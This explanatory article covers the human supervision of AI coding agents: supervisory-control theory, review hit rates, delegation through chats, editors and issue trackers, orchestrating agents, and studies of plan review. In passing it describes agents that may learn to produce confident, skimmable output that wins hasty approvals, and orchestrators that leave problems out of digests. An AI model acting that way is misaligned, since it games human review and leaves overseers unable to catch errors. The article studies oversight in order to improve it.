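# Interfaces and workflows that reduce the load of supervising AI agents

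## What supervising an AI agent involves, and how load and missed errors are measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a window for typed commands), a web browser or a code editor. People who give work to agents supervise them by saying what they want, allowing or refusing particular actions, following the work as it goes and deciding whether to accept the result. Programmers were early users of agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and most research on supervising agents is about programmers. Supervision takes time, attention and mental effort, which together make up the supervision load. Designers of agent software have tried many ways to reduce this load, but reducing it is of little use if people stop catching the agent's errors.

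### A bug fix from start to acceptance

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched a backend developer use Codex to fix order bugs in a trading system. Such a bug might, for example, let an order go through after the customer has cancelled it.

The developer first writes down what the bug is, how to tell that it is fixed, and which parts of the code to leave alone. The agent reads the code and returns a plan, and the developer may notice that the agent has chosen the wrong file. Once the plan is right, the agent starts work. A session is one run of one agent on one task, with its own history. A few minutes in, the agent needs to run a command that would change the test database, so the session stops at a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow that one action. The developer allows it, watches for a while and turns to something else. Meanwhile, the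 software keeps a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons.

Later, the agent reports that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The developer opens the diff, the line-by-line record of what changed in the files, and compares it with the request. Suppose the fix works for whole orders but not for partly filled ones, which no test covers. The developer can describe the problem to the agent and wait for another attempt, or change the three lines by hand. The next step is the pull request, a proposed set of code changes that somebody reviews before merging it into the main code. The developer may also add a sentence about partly filled orders to the instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every session.

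The agent typed nearly all of the code, but the developer still had to describe the job, correct the plan, allow the command, read the diff, deal with the fault and approve the merge. At times in between, the developer had nothing to do and could not know how long the wait would last.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, and it was done in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants long before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict definition in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. The computer senses the state of the process, acts on it and senses the result, with no person in between.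 An autopilot does this with altitude, and a coding agent does something similar when it runs a test, reads the failure and edits the code again. A looser definition also covers computers that only turn commands into detailed actions, or raw data into displays, without immediate feedback.

The term comes from an analogy with managing people: a supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as a cycle of five steps:

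1. planning, including the choice of subgoals;
2. instructing the computer (Sheridan also calls this teaching);
3. monitoring the automatic operation and making small adjustments;
4. intervening when the automation needs overriding;
5. learning from the experience, so as to plan better.

The steps repeat in loops of different lengths. The shortest stays within monitoring, where the supervisor watches, adjusts and watches again. A longer one runs from intervening back to instructing, and the longest runs from learning back to planning. A list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems as a separate function before intervention. This seems sensible for software, where finding out why something failed can take longer than fixing it.

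The workshop participants also recognized that no one can be aware of everything that happens in a complex, half-autonomous system. They thought the system should ideally give the supervisor the information needed for a decision and no more, present it in the most understandable form, flag conditions that may need attention, and suggest courses of action. Four decades later, summaries, notifications and dashboards for AI agents are meant to do much the same things.

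Sheridan and Hennessy warn that how much operators check a system depends on how trustworthy they believe it to be, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts it too little spends extra time checking low-level functions, and past some point would rather do the job without it. An interface can therefore change how much people check without changing the quality of the agent's work.

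### The seven stages of supervising a coding agent

Sheridan based his account on machines that carried out goals and instructions people had specified. A coding agent works out much of the method itself, so Park and colleagues asked whether the five steps still fit. They analysed sessions from 19 developers, each with at least three years of professional or graduate-level research experience. Each developer spent about 40 minutes thinking aloud while using their usual agent on a task from their own project, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised it. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams and recordings.

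| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits, success criteria and an approach | Plan again until satisfied, then Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | More monitoring, Wait, or Review when the run ends; a new Plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor, or Review when the run ends |
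| Review | Reads the diff, runs tests, tries out the feature | Another check; Teach or Manual Fix if dissatisfied; Update Assets or the next Plan if satisfied |
| Teach | Prompts the agent again with a correction | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records lessons in instruction files and documentation | The next Plan |

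Several of these stages differ from Sheridan's. Teaching is no longer a separate step after planning, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's first instruction. The supervisor now teaches only by correcting the agent afterward. Judging the finished work, which Sheridan counts as part of monitoring, is now a separate stage. One participant explained that this is because a plan cannot include everything a person intends, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the guesses show only in the result. The partly filled orders in the bug fix are one such gap. In Sheridan's Learn stage, the supervisor remembers the lesson, whereas Update Assets records it in a file that the agent can use next time.

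Wait may matter most for supervision load, and it has no counterpart in the older account. Some participants used the time to plan the next job or supervise another agent, and one watched YouTube. A ten-minute wait can therefore be a rest or the start of a second session, which adds another diff to read.

Through these loops, effort can shift from one stage to another. A vague plan takes little time to write but may lead to more rounds of Review and Teach. A design that shortens one stage should therefore also be judged by its effect on the others. In a second part of the study, Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads in which developers described putting more effort into planning so that they could watch and correct less. Developers also handed some of the checking to other agents and turned repeated corrections into tests, scripts and instruction files. In the first 30 threads,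 the researchers marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 concerned Review, 204 Plan and 73 Monitor. These counts show what people wrote about in threads chosen for being rich in such discussion, and are weak evidence of hours worked.

The framework also has weaknesses. Participants saw Sheridan's five steps before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew, and 40 minutes is short for a programming job. The seven stages describe where the work lies, but the study did not measure which ways of supervising catch more errors, so other evidence is needed to judge which designs help.

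### Why agents outrun their readers

Much of the load comes from the difference in speed between an agent and its human supervisor. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. The often-quoted figure of 300 is too high as an average, and people who read English as a second language are slower.

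Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a public comparison of AI models, listed speeds of 80 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62 for GPT-6 Astra, both at their "high" setting. Assuming the common rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, those speeds are 3,600 and roughly 2,800 words a minute, or about 15 and 12 times Brysbaert's average reading speed.

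The comparison overstates the problem in some respects, because agents pause while tests run and nobody needs to read every token of a trace. It also understates the problem, because checking a text takes more work than reading it. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246 of them, written by developers using a disciplined method called the Personal Software Process. It found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for a person reviewing alone. At that rate, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code but still missed many. These developers were checking their own programs, and reading someone else's code is probably slower. If a line of code takes about ten tokens (again an assumption), GPT-6 Astra can write 200 lines in just over half a minute.

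Shorter reports help, but a summary half as long may take more than half the time to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares texts by people with rewrites by language models. The rewrites had fewer words and slightly lower predicted total reading times, but they took more time per word, and this increase tended to be larger the more the model had shortened the text. The models also favoured longer and rarer words. The reading times come from a model trained on eye-tracking data, not from timing people as they read these texts, so the result calls for some caution.

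### Measuring effort and missed errors

The plainest measure of effort is time: the minutes a person spends directing and checking, leaving out those in which the agent works alone. Switches between sessions are worth counting too, since someone who returns to a session has to recall what it was for and how far it had got. Neither figure captures strain. For that, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task the person rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did (with 100 the worst). In the full version the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an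 item wins is its weight, and the score is

(weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weight₆ × rating₆) / 15.

Many studies skip the paired comparisons and take the unweighted average of the ratings. Either way, the score measures how the work felt, and a person who approves everything without reading it will probably find the work easy.

Two rates measure how well a reviewer catches errors. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate, and one who accepts everything never raises a false alarm.

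The table below uses invented numbers to compare two review designs. An agent delivers 100 results, of which 20 contain an error and 80 are correct. In the first design, the reviewer reads every diff in full. In the second, the reviewer reads a short summary and clicks to approve.

| | Full diff | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time per result | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time for all 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours |
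| Faulty results caught, of 20 | 16 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 45% |
| Correct results rejected, of 80 | 8 | 4 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Faulty results accepted | 4 | 11 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 88 | 85 |

With the summary, the reviewer spends 70 percent less time and sends back fewer correct results. The share of right decisions hardly changes, but the number of faulty results that get through rises from 4 to 11. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this increase because most of the results are correct. Someone who approved all 100 without reading them would be right 80 times. The problem gets worse as the agent improves. If only 5 results in 100 were faulty, approving everything would be right 95 times and would still miss all 5.

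In everyday use the two columns would be hard to tell apart, and a team that tracks only time and satisfaction would see the summary design as a clear success. Computing a hit rate requires knowing where the errors were, and some errors are silent defects, which the available checks do not reveal. Studies of reviewing therefore often plant known errors in the work.

### Can better interfaces repair the problem?

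Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent systems make people worse at oversight. To approve an agent's step properly, a user has to judge it as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, follow a plan with many steps, and remember the agent's goals, current state and past actions. All of this takes up working memory, which can hold only a limited amount at once. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure the load against what people can hold, but in their view the design of current interfaces does not support it. Under these conditions, they write, people accept suggestions because a machine made them, or develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve.

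The paper's larger claim is that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. It builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less ready when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues point to experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that passing tests prove the code is correct. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If AI developers count hasty approvals as successes in training, their systems may learn to produce confident, skimmable output that leads to more hasty approvals.

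This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, users' accounts of their own boredom, and studies of people working with chatbots, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. This evidence makes it reasonable to infer, but does not directly show, that supervising agents for long periods erodes the ability to supervise them.

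The opposing view is that the problem is poor tools, and that better explanations, traces and logs will give users what they need. The supervisory control workshop's list of what a good system should provide is similar. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this view, and themselves propose showing a finished unit of work as a single diff and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps. But they hold that tools are not enough. Explanations can be wrong or can sway readers before they have formed their own opinion, and assessing them takes the same judgement that heavy use of agents may weaken. They also say that no screen design fully cures the fatigue of a long session, so they look to employers to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them practise without AI. They concede that users may like a system less when it makes them think harder, which is a reason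 not to judge these designs by satisfaction alone.

If bad presentation is the main cause of missed errors, a better interface should raise the hit rate from the first session, and the gain should last. If fatigue and lost skill are the main cause, the hit rate should fall over hours and months regardless of the interface. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case a short trial of a new interface would show the gain but not the decline.

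## Choosing where to delegate: chat, code editor or issue tracker

A developer can give an agent a job in a chat or terminal session, a code editor, or an issue tracker. An issue tracker, such as Linear, Jira or GitHub Issues, is a shared list of bugs and tasks, and each entry is called an issue or ticket. The same model may do the work in all three places, but the places differ in how much the developer has to write beforehand, how much of the run the developer sees, and what the developer can read afterward.

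Park and colleagues cite work that divides oversight into four forms: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterward. Chat and editor sessions allow all four. A ticket relies mostly on control in advance and review afterward, so it saves the time spent watching but needs a good description and a careful review.

### One bug in three places

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* gives this example of a bug. A user turns on "Enable alerts" on a settings page and clicks Save. The page shows "Saved", but after a refresh the alerts are off again.

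In a terminal, the developer starts Codex in the project's folder and types out how to reproduce the bug, which files look suspicious, and what the fix must not change. The manual's sample prompt also asks the agent to reproduce the bug before it proposes a fix. The agent's commands and their output scroll past, and the developer can interrupt at any point. The developer has to remember what they have already ruled out and which window holds this job. The session, which OpenAI calls a thread, is the record of the work, and the developer can resume it later. In a long thread, Codex may summarise earlier material and discard details to fit the model's context, so it may be worth repeating an important restriction.

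In an editor, the developer opens the file where the bug probably is and the file that calls it. The Codex extension automatically passes on the list of open files and any selected text, so the manual's prompt for the same bug is shorter, at two sentences. This works because the developer has already done part of the search, but if they opened the wrong files, the agent may start in the wrong place. The agent changes the developer's own copy of the code, so the developer can look at the surrounding functions, run the app and click Save themselves. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, decisions made in an editor session disappear unless the developer commits them (saves them in the project's history). GitHub is promoting its ticket-based agent here, and the loss is smaller in a tool like Codex that lets people reopen threads, but colleagues will not normally see a thread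 on someone else's computer.

To delegate through an issue tracker, the developer assigns a GitHub issue to Copilot, GitHub's agent, and can add an instruction. The agent starts a session on a temporary remote machine and opens a pull request with a checklist, which it ticks off as it works, according to GitHub. The developer can watch the log and type corrections but doesn't have to. When the agent finishes, it adds the developer as a reviewer. The developer can then merge the change, edit it, or mention Copilot in a comment describing what to fix, and the agent adds to the same pull request. The issue, pull request and log remain available to the whole team. Each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes and can change only one repository, the project's folder of code and its history.

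Suppose the agent makes the setting survive a refresh by storing it in the browser instead of in the user's account. The steps that reproduced the bug no longer trigger it, but alerts are still off when the user logs in on a phone. A developer following the terminal might notice within minutes that the agent is using browser storage, and one working in the editor could see the changed file. With the ticket, the developer probably won't have a chance to notice until review, up to an hour later. An issue stating that the setting must follow the user across devices might have prevented the error, but someone would have had to think of that requirement before the work began.

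The table below compares chat, code editors and issue trackers. The entries are inferences from how the products work and what their users report, and none of the sources measured the three side by side.

| | Chat or terminal | Code editor | Issue tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fully the developer must specify the task | Loosely at first, with details added as the agent reports what it finds | Loosely, since open files and selected lines supply some context | Fully, since the agent may finish before anyone looks |
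| How soon an error can come to light | Within minutes, if the developer is watching | Within minutes, next to the surrounding code | Usually at review, unless someone opens the log |
| What it takes to return after a day away | Rereading the thread and recalling its purpose | The same, plus sorting out half-finished changes in the files | Reading the issue, its status and the pull request |
| How many jobs can run side by side | A few | Usually one per working copy of the code | Many, until reviews pile up |

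A developer who returns to a ticket can easily find the job's purpose in the issue. But if they never saw the work in progress, they have to learn the new code from the diff, which may take longer than rereading a chat thread.

### How current products combine the three

These products increasingly let a person type in one place while the agent runs in another. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes threads that run in the current project folder, in a worktree (a second working copy of the files) or in the cloud. Worktrees help with parallel jobs because two agents editing the same copy can interfere with each other. According to OpenAI's *Codex IDE extension features*, a developer can also turn an editor conversation into a cloud task and later continue it locally, and Codex keeps the context both ways. A developer can therefore work out a vague job in conversation, then let it run unattended.

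Google's Antigravity platform launched with an editor for hands-on work and a manager view for starting and watching several agents. Version 2.0 has a standalone application for managing agents, with the editor still available alongside it. In either one, the developer can view what Google calls artifacts, which include plans, screenshots, browser recordings and a final walkthrough. Google presents artifacts as proof of a fix that developers can check instead of reading the code. For the settings bug, a recording of the alerts staying on after a refresh would look convincing but would not show the fault on the phone.

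GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that every session of its cloud agent opened a pull request until March 2026, when GitHub added an intermediate option. The agent can now work on a branch, a separate line of changes, where the developer can read the diff and ask for revisions before involving other reviewers. It can also research the code or write a plan first. These options are available only on GitHub's own site, and sessions started in Linear, Jira, Slack or Teams go straight to a pull request. Delegating from Linear lets the developer stay in the tracker, but it removes a convenient chance to correct the work before the pull request opens. The developer can still correct the agent while it works by mentioning it in a comment, as GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026) describes.

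Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction* defines five states for an agent session: pending, active, error, awaiting input and complete. The agent can post its reasoning and tool calls to the issue, ask the user a question, and report a result or a failure. The user can signal the agent to stop. Since July 2025, the person who delegates an issue has remained its main assignee, with the agent listed as a contributor. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* (2025) explains this change as a matter of accountability. The issue also stays in that person's own list, so they do not have to remember what they delegated.

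An issue tracker also lets teammates step in, and it can start an agent without anyone delegating the task. Saarinen's *Now Linear writes the code, too* describes sessions that any team member can follow, redirect or take over. Linear's customers can also set up a rule that starts the agent as soon as a bug report arrives. The agent investigates, writes a fix if it is confident that there is one, opens a pull request and tags an engineer. OpenAI supports similar rules for Codex. Under such a rule, nobody checks whether the report is clear enough to act on before the agent starts, so the reviewer has to judge that as well as the code.

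### Symphony: an agent for every open ticket

OpenAI's Symphony takes ticket delegation further. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, report that most engineers on their team could comfortably handle three to five interactive sessions at a time. With more, they forgot which session was doing what and spent their time nudging agents back on track and investigating stalled runs. The team decided to supervise tickets instead of sessions.

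Symphony is a written specification for a service, which other teams can build for themselves. The service works roughly as follows:

1. It checks the issue tracker at regular intervals for open issues that no unfinished issue is blocking.
2. It gives each one a separate workspace and starts a Codex session there, up to a fixed number at once.
3. It combines the text of the issue with standing instructions from a file called WORKFLOW.md, which the team keeps with its code.
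4. It restarts agents that crash or stall, and stops a run if someone moves the issue to a state that rules out further work.
5. The run ends when the issue reaches an agreed state, which may be "Human Review" rather than "Done".

For a large job, an agent first writes a plan. Once the engineers are satisfied with it, the agent divides the work into issues that depend on each other. In one case, agents started updating React, a library for building web interfaces, only after the project had moved to a build tool called Vite. Agents also file new issues when they notice something outside their current task. Product managers and designers can use the system too, by describing a feature and getting back a review package that includes a video of it in the real product.

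On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks. This figure comes from the company that sells Codex, and it measures output, not review time or the number of faults reviewers missed. Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge one drawback: they could no longer steer an agent during its run, and sometimes the result missed the goal completely. When that happened, they improved the tests, tools and documentation for the next attempt instead of repairing the result by hand. Park and colleagues call this stage Update Assets.

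The team also believes it loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, because an engineer can discard the work, but this is true only when someone notices the error. Under the specification, the agent typically updates the issue and moves it between states itself. An issue in "Human Review" therefore shows only that the agent has reported itself finished, and a person still has to check whether it did the job.

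### One chat that runs the others

In a mixed form, the person chats with one orchestrating agent, which starts other sessions, gives them work and reports back. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes how he came to run his small Mac software company this way. Before that, he kept several threads open and coordinated them himself, copying bug reports from his customer support thread into coding threads and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

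In the summer of 2026, the Codex app began letting one thread start others and send them messages. Groth gave each project an orchestrator that writes no code. It creates a visible session for each piece of work and collects the questions that come up in one place for him to answer. After about a month, he found it easier to keep projects apart, but he still often opened individual threads. He then moved the same setup to Claude Code with the Opus 5.5 model, which he found much better at following up with the other agents and bringing him only what needed his attention. He credits the model for the improvement. Anthropic offers a similar cloud setup, in which a project thread coordinates several agent threads.

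Groth's present system borrows much from ticket delegation. Each agent is responsible for one outcome, works in its own worktree and takes its instructions from a GitHub issue, and a fresh agent reviews the pull request. Each project has an orchestrator, and another orchestrator oversees them, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a digest every morning. Kandev, an open-source tool, offers a similar mixture but starts from a board of tickets. Its agents can create subtasks and message each other, and a person who wants to look more closely can use its chat, editor and terminal.

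An orchestrator reduces the number of conversations a person has to follow, but it also filters the evidence they see. If it answers a question it should have passed on, or leaves a problem out of the digest, the person may never find out.

One person can check very little at Groth's pace. One of his products had 662 pull requests merged in five days, or about 132 a day. If he had reviewed them for twelve hours a day, he would have had under five and a half minutes for each. That is enough for about 18 lines at the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk recommend as an upper limit. Agents must have done most of the checking, and counts of commits and merges don't measure how well they did it.

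### What the pull requests show

Agents that return pull requests leave a public record, which researchers have begun to analyse. Many of them use the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). These counts measure adoption. The outcomes of the pull requests are more informative, but they provide only indirect evidence about supervision load and errors.

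Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, accept agents' work less often than human work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found this within the same popular repositories, and that Watanabe and colleagues found it for Claude Code when they compared its pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects. The second comparison makes it harder to attribute the difference to who submitted the pull requests.

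Merge rates vary widely. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8 percent of agent-assisted pull requests, and 54.9 percent of the merged ones needed no further changes. Maintainers therefore merged about 46 percent of the total unchanged and 38 percent after changes, and did not merge the other 16 percent. *VeeReview* cites another study, of agents' bug fixes in AIDev, in which 46.41 percent were not merged. The two samples contain different agents and kinds of work. Developers may also have checked some of the agent-assisted changes before submitting them, so the higher merge rate may partly reflect their effort.

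The reasons for rejection are less clear than one would hope. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 353 rejected pull requests:

| Apparent reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Process, such as duplicates, inactivity or a newer change that replaced this one | 110 | 31.2% |
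| Unknown, often because someone closed the pull request without comment | 117 | 33.1% |

The paper concludes that the agents' failures were not the main cause. But technical failures account for 53 percent of the explained rejections, so the conclusion depends on including the third that nobody explained. Duplicates and abandoned changes also matter for supervision load, because someone may have spent time on them before closing them.

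*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites an analysis in which, for every agent, larger changes were less likely to be merged. This is a reason to keep tickets small, although larger changes probably also come from harder tasks.

None of these rates measures how often agents succeed. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged, for both people and agents. More review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests but a lower chance for agents' pull requests. Comments may be a poor way to correct an agent, or reviewers may write more when an agent's change already has problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which being merged was a poor indicator of code quality after the merge.

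Time to merge is also a poor measure of effort, because much of it can be waiting. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* describes a randomized trial at Microsoft in which automatic reminders about overdue pull requests cut the time to resolve them by 60 percent. GitHub gives administrators the median time to merge for its cloud agent's pull requests, but a drop could result from better code, quicker replies or less careful reading.

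None of these studies compares the three places to delegate under controlled conditions. A pull request in AIDev may have started in a terminal or a ticket, and Park and colleagues did not compare interfaces. A fair test would give similar developers the same tasks in each place and measure time and hit rate.

### Matching the place to the task

Until someone runs such a test, the best guides are how each form works and its users' experience. The makers largely agree. GitHub suggests giving its cloud agent straightforward issues from the backlog, and Linear's *OpenAI Codex agent* (2025) recommends delegating well-defined issues. The Symphony team still uses interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and for work that calls for judgement and experience.

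A ticket is a good choice when the developer can describe a correct result in advance, a failed attempt would do little harm, and a test or a quick look would reveal a mistake. The settings bug qualifies once the issue mentions other devices and a test covers them. If the developer can't yet describe the result, it is better to start in a chat, where they can ask the agent to investigate and then write a ticket from what it finds.

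Some tasks, such as moving customer records to a new database, are clear but can do serious harm if done wrong. Watching the session is worthwhile for these tasks, at least until the agent has made the decisions the rest of the work depends on. Approving a plan first can catch some of the same mistakes.

Other tasks are easy to describe but hard to check. A change to how a shop rounds sales tax may pass every test and still be wrong for a few orders. An editor suits such a task because the developer can follow each change next to the code it affects, though they may still miss the error. When the three considerations conflict, the difficulty of checking should usually count most, because a clear ticket and an easy retry help little if nobody can tell that the first attempt failed.

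## Reviewing the plan before the run or the result after it

A person who delegates a job to an agent can review and correct its proposed steps before it starts, check the result after it finishes, or do both. A plan is much shorter than the work it leads to, and changing a line in it is easier than redoing the work. But a plan shows only some of the faults that can spoil a job, and people often miss even those.

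### Planning together in Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Magentic-UI is an open-source research tool from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, call its form of plan review co-planning. One task in their user study asks how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they go four times a year. Such a task goes through these steps:

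1. If the request seems unclear, the agent asks a question.
2. It writes a plan in ordinary language. Here the first step might be to look up the prices and the second to work out the difference.
3. The user edits the steps directly, asks for a change in a message, or requests a new plan. They might add that the prices must come from the aquarium's own website.
4. The user accepts the plan, and only then does the agent start.
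5. The agent works through the steps while a progress bar shows how far it has got. If the plan stops working, it proposes a new one for approval.

Mozannar and colleagues expect co-planning to clear up ambiguous requests, reduce how closely people need to watch the run afterward, and let people add what they know. A sensible plan for buying a laptop charger might start at Amazon, for example, but the user may know that only the manufacturer sells the official one.

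A language model played the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, so that the system could be tested without recruiting people. The agent answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly alone and 51.9 percent with the simulated user, which had a human-written solution plan for each question. The simulated user also helped during the run and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks, so the gain can't be credited to plan review alone. The test also doesn't account for the boredom a human user might feel.

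*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a document where a scientist already keeps notes. The scientist highlights a question, chooses one of several plans the agent proposes, and edits it like any bulleted list. They can assign each step to the agent or to themselves. For example, the agent might search for papers and the scientist might pick out the important ones. They can also run one step, delete irrelevant papers from its output, and rewrite the remaining steps before going on. This lets them correct the plan using what they learn from earlier steps, but they have to come back between steps to do it.

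### Plan modes and written specifications

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent prepares a plan for approval before it changes any code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose plan has seven parts: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, the criteria for verifying the work, and the risks. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments. With the order bugs in the trading system, the user would see from the list of files that the agent had chosen the wrong one, and might see from the verification criteria that no test covers partly filled orders.

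Specification-first tools require more writing. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent drafts a description of what the software should do, people correct it, and an agent builds from the corrected version. If the code then doesn't match the specification, the team decides which is wrong. Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec support this workflow. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found specification files in over 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all added since the start of 2025.

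Those files show that the method is popular, but there is less evidence that it works. *Spec-Driven Development* mentions controlled studies in which human-refined specifications reduced errors by up to 50 percent, but that is a best case from research the paper calls nascent. The quality of a specification also matters, and *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices for writing a good one, which suggests that it can take a lot of work.

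Developers mostly describe this work as worthwhile. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) plan with the agent to avoid review and repairs later, although one said they don't always know in advance how much guidance an agent will need. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds code much less tiring to review after telling the agent exactly how to build it. Some Reddit users in Park and colleagues' study had several agents criticize a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps in it. These reports come from people who chose to work this way, and a developer who finds a review easier may also be reading less carefully.

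### Which faults a plan can show

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI in Mozannar and colleagues' study. They often edited the plans, usually to add a preference, and several thought the agent followed the plans faithfully. But many of the results were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) analysed the same sessions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and found that 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium task gave wrong results. When the task was to collect every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, 5 of 10 attempts failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section.

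The table below sorts such faults by whether someone reading the plan could find them. The first and third examples are invented, and the others come from the study.

| Fault | Example | Visible in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | The agent works out the price of the passes, not the saving | Yes |
| Wrong source | It takes the aquarium's prices from another website | Yes, if the plan names the source |
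| Excessive scope | It buys the passes as well as comparing prices | Yes, if buying is listed as a step |
| Page not scrolled | It misses recipes further down the page | No |
| Wrong value | It uses Monday's prices when the user asked for a weekend | No, since the plan can give the right day |
| Assumption made midway | It assumes that the family doesn't live in Washington State | Only if the reader knows that residency matters |

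A more detailed plan might have prevented the recipe errors, for example by telling the agent to scroll to the end of the appetizer section. But the user would have had to foresee the problem, and some participants already found the plans too wordy.

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and found that they most often listed the steps, the files involved and the tests. None dealt with clarifying the requirements. A reviewer can easily spot a wrong file in such a plan but may not be able to tell that the agent has misunderstood the purpose of the change.

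### Do people improve the plans they review?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this directly. It analyses data from 248 online participants who completed six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could check and correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent's original plan was flawed in three tasks and correct in the other three.

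| | No involvement | Checks actions only | Edits plan only | Edits plan and checks actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Plans judged correctly | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

He and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if the participant trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. In every group, about half of the judgements were correct. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted all of them without reading would have scored about the same.

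People easily overlooked a fault in the plan for the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained. The unedited plan failed every time, yet only 11 percent of one group that saw it and 20 percent of the other distrusted it. Among people who could edit the plan, the success rate rose to only 10 and 13 percent.

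Editing also damaged good plans. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was correct, and the two groups that couldn't change it succeeded 95 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 and 82 percent for the two groups that could. Overall, plan quality fell slightly when people took part in planning, and the differences in tasks completed were not statistically significant. Taking part also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and made people less confident in the plan without making them better at judging it.

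The agent still got a wrong result in 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, nearly always because it used a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. In a travel task, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check its actions, the success rate rose from 6 to 23 percent, which is still low.

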